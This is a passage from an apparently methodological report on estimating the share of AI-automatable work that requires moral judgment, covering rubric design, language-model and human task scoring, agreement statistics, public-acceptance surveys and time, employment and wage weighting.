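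This can badly distort an estimate for AI agents, which may take over some parts of a job and leave the rest. Suppose moral judgment takes up 20 of every 100 hours an adjuster works, and agents can do 40 of those 100 hours. If the 40 hours are all clerical, the moral-judgment share of the automatable work is zero. If they include all the disputed settlements, the share is 20 out of 40, or 50%. A researcher who knew only the occupation's average would report 20% in both cases. The proxy doesn't supply even that average, because a score of 70 reflects an occupation's rank, not the percentage of time spent on moral judgment.

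Many of the studies that Putka and colleagues reviewed avoid this problem by scoring individual tasks or skills and then combining the results into a figure for each occupation. Working back from occupation ratings to tasks is much harder. A researcher could test whether occupations that share an activity, such as negotiating agreements to resolve disputes, tend to have higher impact ratings. But those occupations share other things, and there are roughly twice as many detailed work activities as rated occupations, so the data can't separate the effect of each activity without further assumptions.

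Averages also hide differences between people in the same occupation. O*NET publishes both the mean and the percentage of workers who chose each answer. The percentages show how much workers disagree, but not why. The 43% of adjusters who didn't report a lot of freedom may work for insurers with stricter rules, or they may handle simpler claims.

The ratings are more useful for choosing which occupations to study closely. A sample could include occupations with high and low scores, along with reactor operators and software developers, for whom the proxy is probably misleading. Coders would then have to read the sampled occupations' task statements.

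## Scoring task descriptions for moral judgment

To score task statements for moral judgment, researchers write a rubric (a definition with a scale and worked examples) and decide whether to apply it to whole tasks or to parts of them. People and language models then score the same items without seeing one another's answers. The researchers measure how closely the scores agree and revise the rubric where it failed. Nobody seems to have published scores for moral judgment alone, but several teams have scored O*NET tasks for something close to it, and their work shows what can go wrong at each step.

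### Writing the rubric

A rubric for moral judgment has to exclude things that only resemble it. Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of MIT created the EPOCH index to identify which human abilities make up for AI's weaknesses. It includes ethics but wasn't meant to measure it separately. According to MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI's shortcomings*, the index sorts those abilities into five groups whose initials spell its name: empathy and emotional intelligence; presence, networking and connectedness; opinion, judgment and ethics; creativity and imagination; and hope, vision and leadership.

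Loaiza and Rigobon grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 750 clusters of similar work. They scored each cluster for risk of automation, potential for augmentation and reliance on EPOCH abilities, then compared the scores with changes in US employment from 2016 to 2024. High automation and augmentation scores were associated with job losses. Reliance on each of the five EPOCH groups was associated with job growth, most strongly for hope and then opinion.

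*How Humans and AI Can Complement Each Other at Work*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also reports that the tasks new to the database in 2024 had higher EPOCH scores than the existing ones, and that workers were doing EPOCH tasks more often. It describes its regressions as non-causal. Senior managers do a lot of work with high EPOCH scores, for example, so anything that increased the number of managers could have produced part of the pattern.

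The opinion group's score is not a reliable measure of moral judgment. *The EPOCH of AI* (Rigobon, 2026), a set of slides, includes moral judgment, ethics and integrity in the group, along with critical thinking, causal reasoning, synthesis and intuition. A statistician working out whether a drug caused a side effect needs causal reasoning, but the answer doesn't depend on whose interests count for more. The group also leaves out altruism, a moral matter that the slides put under empathy. A cluster could get a high opinion score for its ethics, its analysis or both, and the total doesn't distinguish between them. The score's link with job growth could therefore come entirely from the analytical work.

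In *Execution and Evaluation*, the economist Gan (2026) drew a narrower distinction between execution (producing something or carrying out a procedure) and evaluation (judging whether a result or situation is correct, or good enough to use). Gan had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score all 19,265 task statements in a 2021 edition of O*NET from 0 for pure evaluation to 100 for pure execution. The first three columns below come from the rubric's worked examples. The last column applies the three-question test for moral judgment to the same tasks.

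| Task | Routine? | Execution score | Moral judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering patients' details into a record system | Yes | 95 | No |
| Performing complex, non-standard heart surgery | No | 90 | Not in the operation itself |
| Inspecting welds against a specification | Yes | 12 | No |
| Screening loan applications against criteria | Yes | 10 | Not if the criteria settle every case |
| Deciding which grant proposals to fund on scientific merit | No | 5 | Only if merit leaves a choice between applicants' competing claims |

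A task can require evaluation without requiring moral judgment. The welding inspector evaluates welds without deciding whose claims matter more, because the specification already defines what counts as a defect. Work that looks like execution can also require moral judgment. Writing a job reference for a mediocre former employee would probably get a high execution score because it produces a document, but the writer has to balance the employee's prospects against the new employer's interest in an honest account.

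Gan's rubric includes routine and non-routine examples of both execution and evaluation, because people tend to confuse execution with routine work. A rubric for moral judgment could separate it from stakes in the same way, by including a high-stakes task that takes no moral judgment, such as wiring a hospital's backup generator, and a low-stakes task that does, such as deciding which of two employees gets the holiday week off. If raters give the generator a high score and the holiday week a low one, they are scoring stakes instead of moral judgment, and the rubric needs rewriting.

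For tasks that only sometimes require moral judgment, a scale of "usually", "sometimes", "never" and "can't tell" would work better than yes or no. Judges, for example, can choose the sentence in some cases but not in others, so a yes-or-no scale would force a coder to guess which situation the task statement describes. If coders choose "can't tell" for a large part of the list, the statements are too short to answer the question.

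### Choosing what to score

The 750 EPOCH clusters average about 25 tasks each. One groups design reviews from game design, engraving and digital imaging. Clustering lets researchers compare similar work across occupations, which is hard with task statements written for one occupation at a time. But it is risky for scoring moral judgment, because tasks with similar wording can involve very different choices. A cluster for reviewing applications might include both parking permits and asylum. Researchers can check for this by having coders score a few tasks from each cluster separately. If the scores within a cluster are far apart, the cluster is too broad.

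A single task statement can cover several kinds of work. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) used a language model to split 19,281 task statements into 99,157 subtasks, about five per task, and to estimate the share of the task's time each one takes. Three inexpensive models then rated every subtask at four stages of AI: older machine learning, chatbots, reasoning models (which can work through long problems but need a person to run the process) and agents.

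One question was whether a person would still have an advantage over AI. The models could give four reasons for saying yes:

- The work needs a physical presence.
- It depends on a relationship between people.
- It needs institutional authority, because the law, professional rules or public expectations call for a human, as when a doctor signs a diagnosis.
- It needs tacit judgment, the kind of expertise that is hard to write down as rules.

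The table shows how one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the preparation of a tax return.

| Subtask | Share of time | Human advantage over chatbots? | Human advantage over agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and review the client's documents | 20% | Yes | No |
| Compute income, deductions and credits | 25% | Yes | No |
| Enter the data into tax software | 20% | No | No |
| Review the completed return | 15% | Yes | No |
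| Communicate with the client | 12% | Yes | Yes |
| Authorize the return for submission | 8% | Yes | Yes |

Haiku rated people as having the advantage over chatbots for 80% of the task's time, and over both reasoning models and agents for 20%.

The remaining 20% doesn't measure moral judgment. The law may require a person to authorize the return, but by then there may be nothing left to decide. A moral choice is more likely to come up earlier, over a doubtful deduction. If the rules and receipts don't settle whether a client's trip was for business, the preparer has to decide how much benefit of the doubt to give the client at other taxpayers' expense. Haiku rated people as having no advantage over agents in that subtask.

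Tacit judgment is no better as a substitute for moral judgment, because it also covers skills that have nothing to do with ethics. The prompt's examples include "adjudicating an ethically novel case", but also a chef adjusting a recipe to suit the ingredients and a trader sensing the mood of the market.

Dominski and colleagues also had the model sort each subtask into one of seven types of activity. "Decision and judgment" took up 6.1% of task time. The share involving moral judgment could be higher, because each subtask is labeled only with its main type, so a moral choice made while computing deductions counts as information processing. The category also includes decisions that may not involve competing claims, such as setting project priorities and choosing a treatment plan. The 6.1% isn't a percentage of all working time, because every task statement counts equally, however many people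 do the task.

Dominski and colleagues had the same models score each task as a whole to see how splitting tasks into subtasks had changed the results. They compared the overall exposure scores, which combine the human-advantage rating with ratings of how much time AI could save and how much of the task it could finish alone. For agents, Haiku's average score was 47.1 out of 100 when it rated subtasks and 32.6 when it rated whole tasks. Gemini's average fell from 42.7 to 33.7, while GPT's fell only from 40.9 to 38.9. The two methods ranked tasks similarly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.87.

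A study that compares occupations depends mostly on how they rank. A moral-judgment share is an absolute level, and these results suggest that the choice of unit alone could change it a good deal.

Subtasks seem better to score than whole tasks for agentic work, since an agent may do some parts of a task and leave others to a person. The weak point is that one model split each task only once and every rater used the same list, so raters couldn't score any step requiring moral judgment that the model left out. People who do the work should check a sample of the lists and say which decisions are missing.

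### Scoring blind

Coders should work without seeing one another's scores or the result the researchers hope to find. Gan also hid the occupation titles. A coder who sees the titles might give every task on a judge's list a high score for moral judgment and every task on a warehouse clerk's list a low one. But a title can contain information that a coder needs. "Review applications and approve or deny them" describes different work in a parole office than in a parking office. Coders could score a sample of tasks both with and without titles. A large difference between a task's two scores would indicate that its description can't be understood alone.

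Raters can sometimes guess the occupation anyway. Gan's model scored statements in batches of 25, in O*NET order, so neighboring statements often came from the same job. When Gan rescored 500 of them, shuffling the order changed scores by an average of 5.8 points, compared with 2.0 points when the model scored the same shuffled batches again. Listing statements from the same occupation together had moved their scores slightly toward the occupation's average. This barely affected Gan's results for whole occupations. It could matter more for a study of individual tasks, because a judge's clerical work might score a few points higher when listed next to sentencing, but such a study can easily avoid the problem by shuffling the statements.

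Raters can also get the answer from the instructions. Dominski and colleagues described each stage of AI before asking for ratings. They described agents as unable to handle "truly novel situations that require human judgment, ethical reasoning, or stakeholder negotiation" or to replace work requiring a professional license or legal authority. If a model's ratings then show a human advantage in ethical work, the model may only be repeating the instructions.

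The instructions also did not allow the human advantage to increase from one stage to the next, and the researchers corrected ratings that broke this rule. This was reasonable because they wanted to apply one fixed account of AI's progress to every occupation, but it means the human-advantage ratings are not evidence that agents lack moral judgment.

A prompt about moral judgment doesn't need to mention AI, since the three-question test is about the decision, not who makes it. If researchers suspect that a sentence in the prompt is steering the raters, they can delete it and score a sample again.

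### Measuring agreement

Gan tested the execution scores against human opinion. Four people independently scored a random sample of 200 statements without seeing the occupation titles or the model's scores. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the average of the four people's scores, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The four people agreed much less with one another. The average correlation between two coders was 0.52, and their scores for the same statement differed by an average of 23.8 points out of 100. One coder's average score was 55.5 and another's was 74.3. When Gan sorted the scores into evaluation, mixed and execution, two coders' scores fell into the same category for only 58% of statements on average.

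A correlation of 0.81 can coexist with this much disagreement because averaging cancels out some of each person's quirks. Gan estimated the reliability of the four-person average at 0.788. The highest correlation that even a perfect scorer could expect with such an average is the square root of its reliability:

√0.788 ≈ 0.89

By that standard 0.81 is good. Gan also left out each coder in turn and compared how well the model and that coder predicted the average of the other three. The model did better every time, with the largest gap being 0.808 to 0.544. Gan concludes that the model's scores are near the center of human opinion, but doesn't treat them as the truth.

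The average score is less useful for moral judgment. If two coders give a task 0 because they think the rules settle it, and two give it 100 because they think the rules leave a choice, the average is 50, even though no coder scored the task near the middle. Researchers should publish the individual scores along with the average.

Correlation also ignores whether one coder scores consistently higher than another. Suppose one coder scores three tasks at 10, 20 and 30, and another scores them at 60, 70 and 80. Their scores have a correlation of 1. But if a score of 50 or more means that a task requires moral judgment, the first coder has found no such tasks and the second has found three.

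The models in the subtask study showed a similar pattern. The three that Dominski and colleagues used for the final score ranked tasks similarly, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. A fourth, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which they left out, had correlations of 0.80 to 0.83 with the others, but its average exposure score for agents was 27.3, compared with 40.9 to 47.1 for the rest. Anyone calculating a share from such scores would have to decide which model's overall score level to trust.

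Simple percentages of agreement can mislead as well, especially if moral judgment is rare. Suppose two coders each label 10 out of 100 tasks as moral, but only 4 of those are the same tasks. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 that neither picked, so their agreement is 88%, which sounds excellent. Yet two coders who each picked 10 tasks at random would agree on about 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

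κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so agreement between these coders is weak once chance is accounted for.

Rarity also affects the choice of sample. If one task in 20 required moral judgment, a random sample of 200 would contain only about 10 such tasks. In a separate test with two other language models as coders, Gan used 500 statements and deliberately included extra supervisory, diagnostic, reviewing and mixed tasks. This is a good way to find weaknesses in a rubric, but the resulting agreement figure applies to a sample with unusually many hard cases. A study of moral judgment would need extra tasks that are likely to require it, plus a random sample to show how the rubric works on the full list.

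The correlation between the two model coders in that test was 0.991, far higher than the human coders achieved. This probably reflects the models more than the rubric because, as with O*NET's integrity ratings, two models may interpret the same text in the same way, rightly or wrongly. In the subtask study, the researchers also chose their second and third models partly for their agreement with Claude in a pilot. Agreement between models shouldn't replace checking with people. Cost isn't a good reason to skip the human check, since the three models' ratings of every subtask at all four stages cost only about $520, which leaves most of a research budget for coders.

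Researchers can also compare new scores with existing data. Gan compared each occupation's execution score with O*NET's ratings for activities such as inspecting, monitoring and checking information against standards. As expected, occupations with more evaluation in their tasks had higher ratings for these activities. But when Gan used both measures to explain employment growth in 335 white-collar occupations between 2019 and 2025, the new scores added only 0.6 percentage points to the variation explained by O*NET's ratings. With more controls, the new scores added 1.1 points and O*NET's ratings added 5.8.

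Someone who only wants to predict employment in whole occupations gains little from scoring 19,265 statements. The new scores are more useful for studying individual tasks, where they can be paired with scores for what AI can do. A good test of moral-judgment scores would be whether people in a job recognize the differences they show between its tasks.

### What short task statements leave out

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 US workers about 171 tasks in their jobs, mostly done on computers, and kept only tasks that at least three participants knew well. The 33 questions about each task included one on recognizing other people's emotions and one on moral demands, both based on the EPOCH groups. The team then had GPT-4o answer the same questions in the role of a worker and used it to rate 10,131 tasks.

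On average, the model's answers differed from a worker's by 1.10 points on a five-point scale, and workers differed from one another by about 1.02. Adding the model to the group of raters increased a standard measure of their reliability by 0.108, from 0.634 to 0.742. Nearly three-quarters of that increase would have appeared even if the model's ratings had not matched the right tasks, since shuffling them among the tasks still produced an increase of 0.079. The real ratings were significantly better than the shuffled ones, so the model's ratings did reflect something about the tasks.

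The EPOCH questions had the highest rate of large disagreements between the model and the workers, though it was only about 3%. One of the widest gaps was over a task that survey researchers do: "Review, classify, and record survey data in preparation for computer analysis." On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's rating was 0.40 and the human rating was 3.20. These ratings combine all five EPOCH questions, so they don't isolate the moral one. The model's explanation was that the task is routine and technical, with little emotional or moral content. The human explanation was that it needs some new ideas and sometimes calls for emotional and moral judgment.

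How much moral judgment this task requires may depend on the survey. Suppose a company surveys its staff about harassment, and someone writes that a manager "stands too close". The researcher has to decide whether to classify the comment as harassment or something milder, and the choice may affect whether the company investigates. Another employee describes an incident in enough detail for colleagues to guess who wrote it. Recording the answer in full would help the investigation but could expose the writer. None of this is in the O*NET sentence, and a researcher who classifies answers about toothpaste brands may never face such choices. The model's rating fits the toothpaste survey, while the human rating fits the harassment survey. Ranjit and colleagues similarly conclude that both readings can be valid in different contexts.

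The human rating has weaknesses too. People may overstate how demanding their work is. They could also give a high rating for work with no moral content, because the question asks about decisions that require "moral reasoning, accountability, or subjective judgment". A graphic designer choosing between two shades of blue could agree because the choice requires subjective judgment. And Ranjit and colleagues picked this task to illustrate the largest disagreements, so it doesn't show how often a model misses moral content.

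They used a patent-based index to divide the computer tasks in their larger dataset into those more and less likely to be exposed to AI, then compared the two groups on the 33 ratings. Differences in seven ratings passed their tests for size and statistical significance. The more exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, and lower on emotional awareness, in-person contact, building relationships and social support. The moral question wasn't among the seven. This result doesn't support the assumption that the work AI is likely to take over has the least moral content, but it doesn't prove that moral demands are equal in the two groups either, particularly as the ratings came from GPT-4o.

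### Revising the rubric

Having coders write a one-line reason for each score helps researchers see why they disagree. Sometimes the reasons will show that coders understood the rubric differently. For example, one may have counted any serious mistake as a moral matter, while another counted only choices between people's competing claims that had no settled answer. A clearer definition or another worked example should fix that.

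In other cases the coders will have imagined different workplaces, as with the two surveys. Changing the rubric can't resolve these disagreements, because the coders lack information about the job. Researchers can ask people who do the task how often it requires moral judgment, or split the task description into versions, such as classifying answers about products and classifying complaints about colleagues. If they do neither, "can't tell" is a more accurate label than an average of the coders' guesses.

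The coders should then test the new rubric on statements they haven't seen, because once they have discussed the harassment survey, they will probably agree about it whether or not the rubric has improved.

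## Asking workers and the public which work should stay with people

Researchers can ask people which work should stay with humans, and why, instead of scoring task descriptions. The answers measure preference and acceptance, not how much moral judgment the work requires. For example, a claims adjuster might want to keep phoning claimants because it is pleasant, and to give up disputed settlements because they are stressful.

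### What workers want

Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University surveyed workers about their own tasks for *Future of Work with AI Agents*, the study that cut O*NET's list to 2,131 regular computer tasks. Between January and May 2025, they recruited workers through the survey platform Prolific, the freelance marketplace Upwork and LinkedIn, then dropped occupations with fewer than ten respondents. That left 1,500 workers and 844 tasks in 104 occupations.

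Each worker began by talking about their job and how they imagined using AI in it. They then rated only tasks they had done before. For each one they considered how much they enjoyed it and whether losing it to AI might cost them their job, and then rated how much they wanted AI to do it for them, from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Entirely"). They also placed the task on the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels of human involvement:

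| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles the whole task alone |
| H2 | The agent needs a little human input to do its best work |
| H3 | Agent and person are equal partners, and do better together than either would alone |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to finish the task |
| H5 | The agent can't function without continuous human involvement |

Workers' average desire for automation was above the midpoint of the scale for 46.1% of tasks. On the agency scale, H3, an equal partnership between the worker and the AI, was the most common level in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5, which means the task depends fully on human involvement.

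Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks by what agents could do at the time. Workers and experts agreed on the level for only 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and less for the remaining quarter. The gap was especially wide for financial examiners, who check that banks obey the law. The examiners' most common level was H4, while the experts' was H1.

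This gap doesn't show that workers see moral content that experts miss, because the question was how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who chose H4 may just have expected the AI to do a bad job alone. The experts' use of H5, the top level, had little to do with ethics either, since the only occupations they mostly rated H5 were mathematicians and aerospace engineers.

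Workers who chose H3 or higher could pick reasons from a list that included wanting control over high-stakes decisions, the need for specialist knowledge, and the task's "ethical, sensitive, or subjective aspects". The last option is the closest to moral judgment, but like the moral question in Ranjit and colleagues' survey, it also covers matters of taste. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a newer survey about AI agents, similarly combines human understanding, empathy and emotional judgment into one reason, so a person who ticks it could mean any of them.

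When workers described in their own words how they imagined using AI, 28.0% expressed fears, concerns or negative feelings. Of these workers, 45.0% didn't trust AI to be accurate or reliable, 23.0% feared losing their jobs, and 16.3% mentioned a lack of human qualities, such as a human touch, creative control or a say in decisions. That last group is less than 5% of everyone surveyed. The question didn't mention ethics, though, so workers with moral objections may not have thought to bring them up.

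The ratings for individual tasks are also a poor guide to how much moral judgment those tasks require. Travel clerks gave AI only 1.50 out of 5 for tracing lost baggage. Computer research scientists gave it 4.17 for approving and adjusting budgets, even though a budget can favor one group's project at another's expense.

Some of these oddities are probably noise. After accounting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, Shao and colleagues estimated that differences between tasks made up only about 5% of the remaining variation in the desire for automation. The rest came from differences between people answering about the same task. Tasks had at most about eight ratings each on average, and the standard formula for the reliability of an average of k ratings gives:

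k × 0.05 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.05) ≈ 0.30 when k = 8

Gan's four coders reached an agreement of 0.788 when they scored tasks for execution. Each worker's preferences may be worth knowing, but these averages give little information about any one task.

### Objections based on performance and on principle

People may object to an AI therapist's performance or object on principle. Those who avoid it because it gives bad advice should change their minds if the advice improves, but those who think it wrong to hand a grieving person over to a machine would still object. Principled objections correspond to what Daniel Susskind calls moral limits in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

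Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, tried to separate these objections by surveying 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Participants rated a sample of occupations twice, first for AI as it was at the time, then for an imagined AI that did the job better than a human and at lower cost (Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*). Friis and Riley also developed a scale for moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for something is wrong whatever the benefits.

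The public supported automating 30% of occupations with the AI available at the time, and 58% if AI were better and cheaper. They considered 12% of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, off-limits however well AI performed.

Friis and Riley conclude that resistance in most occupations is about performance, but their percentages support this less clearly than the conclusion suggests. Automation initially lacked public support in 70% of occupations, and that fell to 42% when the AI was described as better and cheaper. People ruled out 12% of occupations on moral grounds, which leaves about 30% where they didn't reject AI categorically but still didn't support automation. Support may have grown in those occupations without passing the cutoff, or people may have had reasons that are neither about performance nor strong enough to count as repugnance, such as sympathy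 for workers who would lose their jobs.

It's also hard to know what people imagined. A participant told to suppose that AI outperforms a priest may not have believed it possible, so their doubt about its performance could look like an objection on principle.

### What predicts acceptance

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked about particular uses of AI instead of whole occupations. They drew up 100 uses, from thanking an AI assistant to letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and 589 people in the United States each judged 12 of them. Participants ticked which of five qualities applied to each use (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, and reducing accountability), then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

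The team left out one use at a time, fitted a formula to the other 99, and predicted the average acceptability rating of the one left out. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability. When the formula included only risk and benefit, they accounted for 69.6%, so people seem to consider more than risks and benefits.

For the 40 uses by organizations, the fitted formula was:

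acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64R + 1.05B − 2.27D − 2.62U − 0.99A

Each letter in the formula is the proportion of people, from 0 to 1, who ticked the corresponding quality, in the order listed above. For AI that makes hiring decisions without human review, the proportions were 0.64, 0.45, 0.27, 0.51 and 0.68. The formula gives 2.72, and the actual average was 2.73. For AI that grades student work without human review, the formula gives 3.46, and the actual average was 3.23. Both uses were in the data used to fit the formula, so these near matches aren't independent tests of it.

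They do help to explain why people objected more to AI hiring than to AI grading. Similar proportions thought AI reduced accountability in hiring (68%) and in grading (67%), but 51% thought AI hiring was unnatural, compared with 25% for AI grading. This difference accounts for 0.68 of the 0.74 points between the two predictions. Whether using AI for a task seems unnatural is separate from whether the task involves weighing people's claims. A hiring manager choosing between applicants may have to weigh such claims, and so may a teacher deciding whether to accept a late essay.

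The 91.4% is for average ratings, which hide a lot of disagreement between individuals. Differences between uses made up 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings. The same people judged both whether a use was acceptable and what qualities it had, so someone who disliked a use may have ticked bad qualities to match. To reduce this problem, Eriksson and colleagues measured the qualities separately among people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, then averaged the two. The qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation in acceptability.

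### Protected work and morally demanding work

The table compares some of the acceptability ratings from Eriksson and colleagues with the result of the three-question test for moral judgment.

| Use of AI | Acceptability (1–7) | Moral judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | Yes, where the law allows a range |
| Performing surgery with no doctor present | 1.90 | Not in the operation itself |
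| Flying passenger planes with no pilot on board | 1.94 | Rarely |
| Deciding asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | Yes, where the evidence leaves doubt |
| Hiring without human review | 2.73 | Sometimes |
| Grading without human review | 3.23 | Sometimes |
| Setting employees' pay and rewards | 3.58 | Yes, where no pay scale settles it |
| Deciding eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | Yes, where the rules leave a choice |

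People objected strongly to AI sentencing, which involves a lot of moral judgment, and almost as strongly to robot surgery and pilotless planes, which are dangerous but mostly technical. They were much closer to neutral about AI deciding who gets benefits, even though these decisions also require moral judgment. For example, an official deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment has to weigh that person's need against fairness to others who followed the rules.

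The wording may explain part of the pattern. The descriptions of sentencing, hiring and grading ruled out human review, while those of pay and benefits didn't mention it. Some participants may have found AI decisions about benefits more acceptable because they pictured an official checking them.

The occupations in Friis and Riley's survey are similarly mixed. On their seven-point repugnance scale, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and administrative law judges 5.62. People in all three jobs sometimes have to decide whose claim comes first, as when a childcare worker alone with two crying children chooses which to comfort. But athletes scored 5.52, and running a race takes almost no moral judgment. Transportation planners scored only 2.38, though moving a bus route may give one neighborhood a faster trip to work and leave another with no way to get there. Friis and Riley's examples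 of off-limits work don't include lending either, even though a lender may have to decide whether a borrower who has lost a job gets another month to pay.

Moral content does seem to cause some objections. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, found that people think algorithms are more likely than human decision-makers to maximize some measured outcome, and that they dislike this approach when a choice involves a moral trade-off. An algorithm that allocates hospital beds to save the most lives might offend someone who thinks the patient who has waited longest has a right to the next bed. This objection is about moral judgment in the sense used here, but an overall acceptance score mixes it with fear of accidents, distaste for the unnatural and affection for particular professions.

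A researcher who used public acceptance to calculate the share of work that requires moral judgment would therefore include the athletes and exclude much of the work on benefits. The choice of weights could distort that share further. Friis and Riley found that occupations facing resistance tend to pay more, so these occupations would make up a larger share of wages than of workers.

### Whether objections last

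Most participants in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* didn't oppose using AI, but most of those who did said that proof of its benefits wouldn't change their minds. People may be wrong, though, about how they would react to a service they haven't tried.

Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of a particular use of AI generally accepted it more. For uses by organizations, the typical correlation between experience and acceptance was 0.21. People who already like AI may seek it out, which would produce the same pattern, although they often can't choose whether an employer or government office uses it.

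*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) gives stronger evidence from a field experiment that randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. A third group could choose, according to the earlier abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Applicants accepted job offers at similar rates after either kind of interview and gave the interviews similar ratings. Nearly four in five of those with a choice picked the AI, perhaps for convenience, as eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports. They did so even though applicants found the AI's voice significantly less natural, and seeming unnatural had counted heavily against AI in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues.

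The AI only conducted the interviews, and human recruiters read the results and decided whom to hire. The experiment suggests that people who object to AI making a decision may not mind it gathering the information. It doesn't show that applicants would accept AI hiring without human review, which scored 2.73.

Evidence from workplaces is harder to interpret. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that studies of workers' preferences mostly cover what workers want AI to do, not what happens when they have to work with it. Fortune (2026) reported that 29% of employees in a survey by the AI company Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. That figure may overstate lasting opposition to AI, because the survey's examples of sabotage included putting company information into unapproved public AI tools, and an employee who does that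 may simply prefer a different AI.

Continued use can also make people seem more accepting of an AI service than they are. A shopper who dislikes the service can go elsewhere, which gives the company a reason to listen. Someone who needs unemployment benefits has only one office to apply to, and will probably use whatever system it has installed. A researcher who counted those applications as acceptance would miss the objections of the people with the most to lose from an unfair decision.

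## Calculating the share of automatable work

Once every task has a label for moral judgment and another for whether agents can do it, the moral-judgment share is a fraction:

share = Σ wᵢaᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢaᵢ

For each task i, aᵢ is 1 if agents can complete it to an acceptable standard and 0 otherwise, and mᵢ is 1 if it requires moral judgment and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the task's size, such as the hours people spend on it. The denominator is the total amount of automatable work, and the numerator is the amount of that work that requires moral judgment.

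The table applies this to a claims adjuster, using invented figures.

| Task | Share of time | Automatable? | Moral judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording data | 30% | Yes | No |
| Checking policy terms | 25% | Yes | No |
| Deciding ambiguous claims | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Negotiating settlements | 20% | No | Yes |
| Inspecting damage | 10% | No | No |

Agents can do the tasks that fill 70% of the adjuster's time. Deciding ambiguous claims, the only one of these tasks that requires moral judgment, takes up 15% of the adjuster's time, so the share is 15/70, or about 21%. If every task counts equally, the share is one in three, or 33%. Using the whole job as the base would add negotiation and give 35%, but that figure includes moral judgment an agent would not take over.

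Most real tasks are only partly automatable, and only part of the work requires moral judgment. Suppose agents can do half of a task, and 40% of the task requires moral judgment. Multiplying the two gives an overlap of 20% of the task, or 40% of the automatable half, but this assumes the moral parts are spread evenly. They could all be in the half that agents can do, or all in the other half, so the share of the automatable half that requires moral judgment could be anything from 0% to 80%. Only scoring the parts of the task separately can narrow that range.

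Averages for whole occupations have the same problem. Gan also scored tasks for whether a leading language model could do them. White-collar occupations with more evaluation tended to have more work that AI could do, with a modest correlation of 0.35. This is a reason not to assume that automatable work has the same mix of tasks as the rest of a job, although evaluation isn't the same as moral judgment.

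### Weighting by time, employment and wages

O*NET records how often workers do each task but not how long it takes. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) converts these frequencies into approximate shares of working time. It counts a daily task as 260 occurrences a year and a task done hourly or more often as 2,080. It then averages the counts across workers, using zero for anyone who never does the task, and divides each task's average by the total for the occupation. The result is a share of time only if every task takes the same amount of time per occurrence.

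Assuming that every task takes the same amount of time could easily understate the share of work that requires moral judgment. If an adjuster enters data every hour and decides one disputed claim a day, disputes make up 260 of the 2,340 tasks in a year, or 11%. If a dispute takes four times as long as a data entry, disputes take up 33% of the time spent on these tasks.

Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption that routine and non-routine tasks take equally long. When they doubled the length of non-routine tasks, the original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new ones. When they made non-routine tasks five times as long, the original shares explained 56%. The shares are therefore fairly robust to small differences in duration. But a moral-judgment share depends on a particular group of tasks, so researchers should ask workers how long those tasks take.

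On average, an occupation's three largest tasks make up 31% of its labor, so a wrong label on one of them can noticeably change the result. Across the 8,491 tasks in the study's economy-wide analysis, the largest 10% account for 61% of all labor. A team that can check only 850 labels by hand should probably start with those.

Some studies use a simpler weighting that counts O*NET's core tasks twice as much as its supplementary ones. Gan did this and found that other weights barely changed the occupations' execution scores. The choice of weights may matter more for moral judgment, which could depend on one or two tasks in a job, as in the adjuster example.

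To get a figure for a whole company or country, researchers also have to decide how much weight to give each occupation. Suppose an insurer has 100 adjusters earning $80,000 each and 300 clerks earning $40,000 each. The adjusters divide their time as in the table. Agents could do 80% of the clerks' work, none of which requires moral judgment. The insurer's moral-judgment share is about 5% when weighted by employment. It rises to about 8% when weighted by wages, because the adjusters earn more.

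Bouquet and Sheffi found a similar gap for AI exposure across the US economy. Tasks that a language model could speed up only with added software made up about 52% of the wage bill but 42% of employment. Tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up made up about another 15% of each. Bouquet and Sheffi divided each occupation's pay among its tasks according to their shares of labor, without estimating whether an hour spent settling a dispute is worth more than an hour of data entry, so the gap comes entirely from differences in pay between occupations.

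Employment weights suit questions about how people spend their working hours, and wage weights suit questions about what employers pay for. Neither reflects how many people a decision affects. An official may take five minutes to choose a default deadline for benefit claims, and thousands of claimants may then have to meet it.

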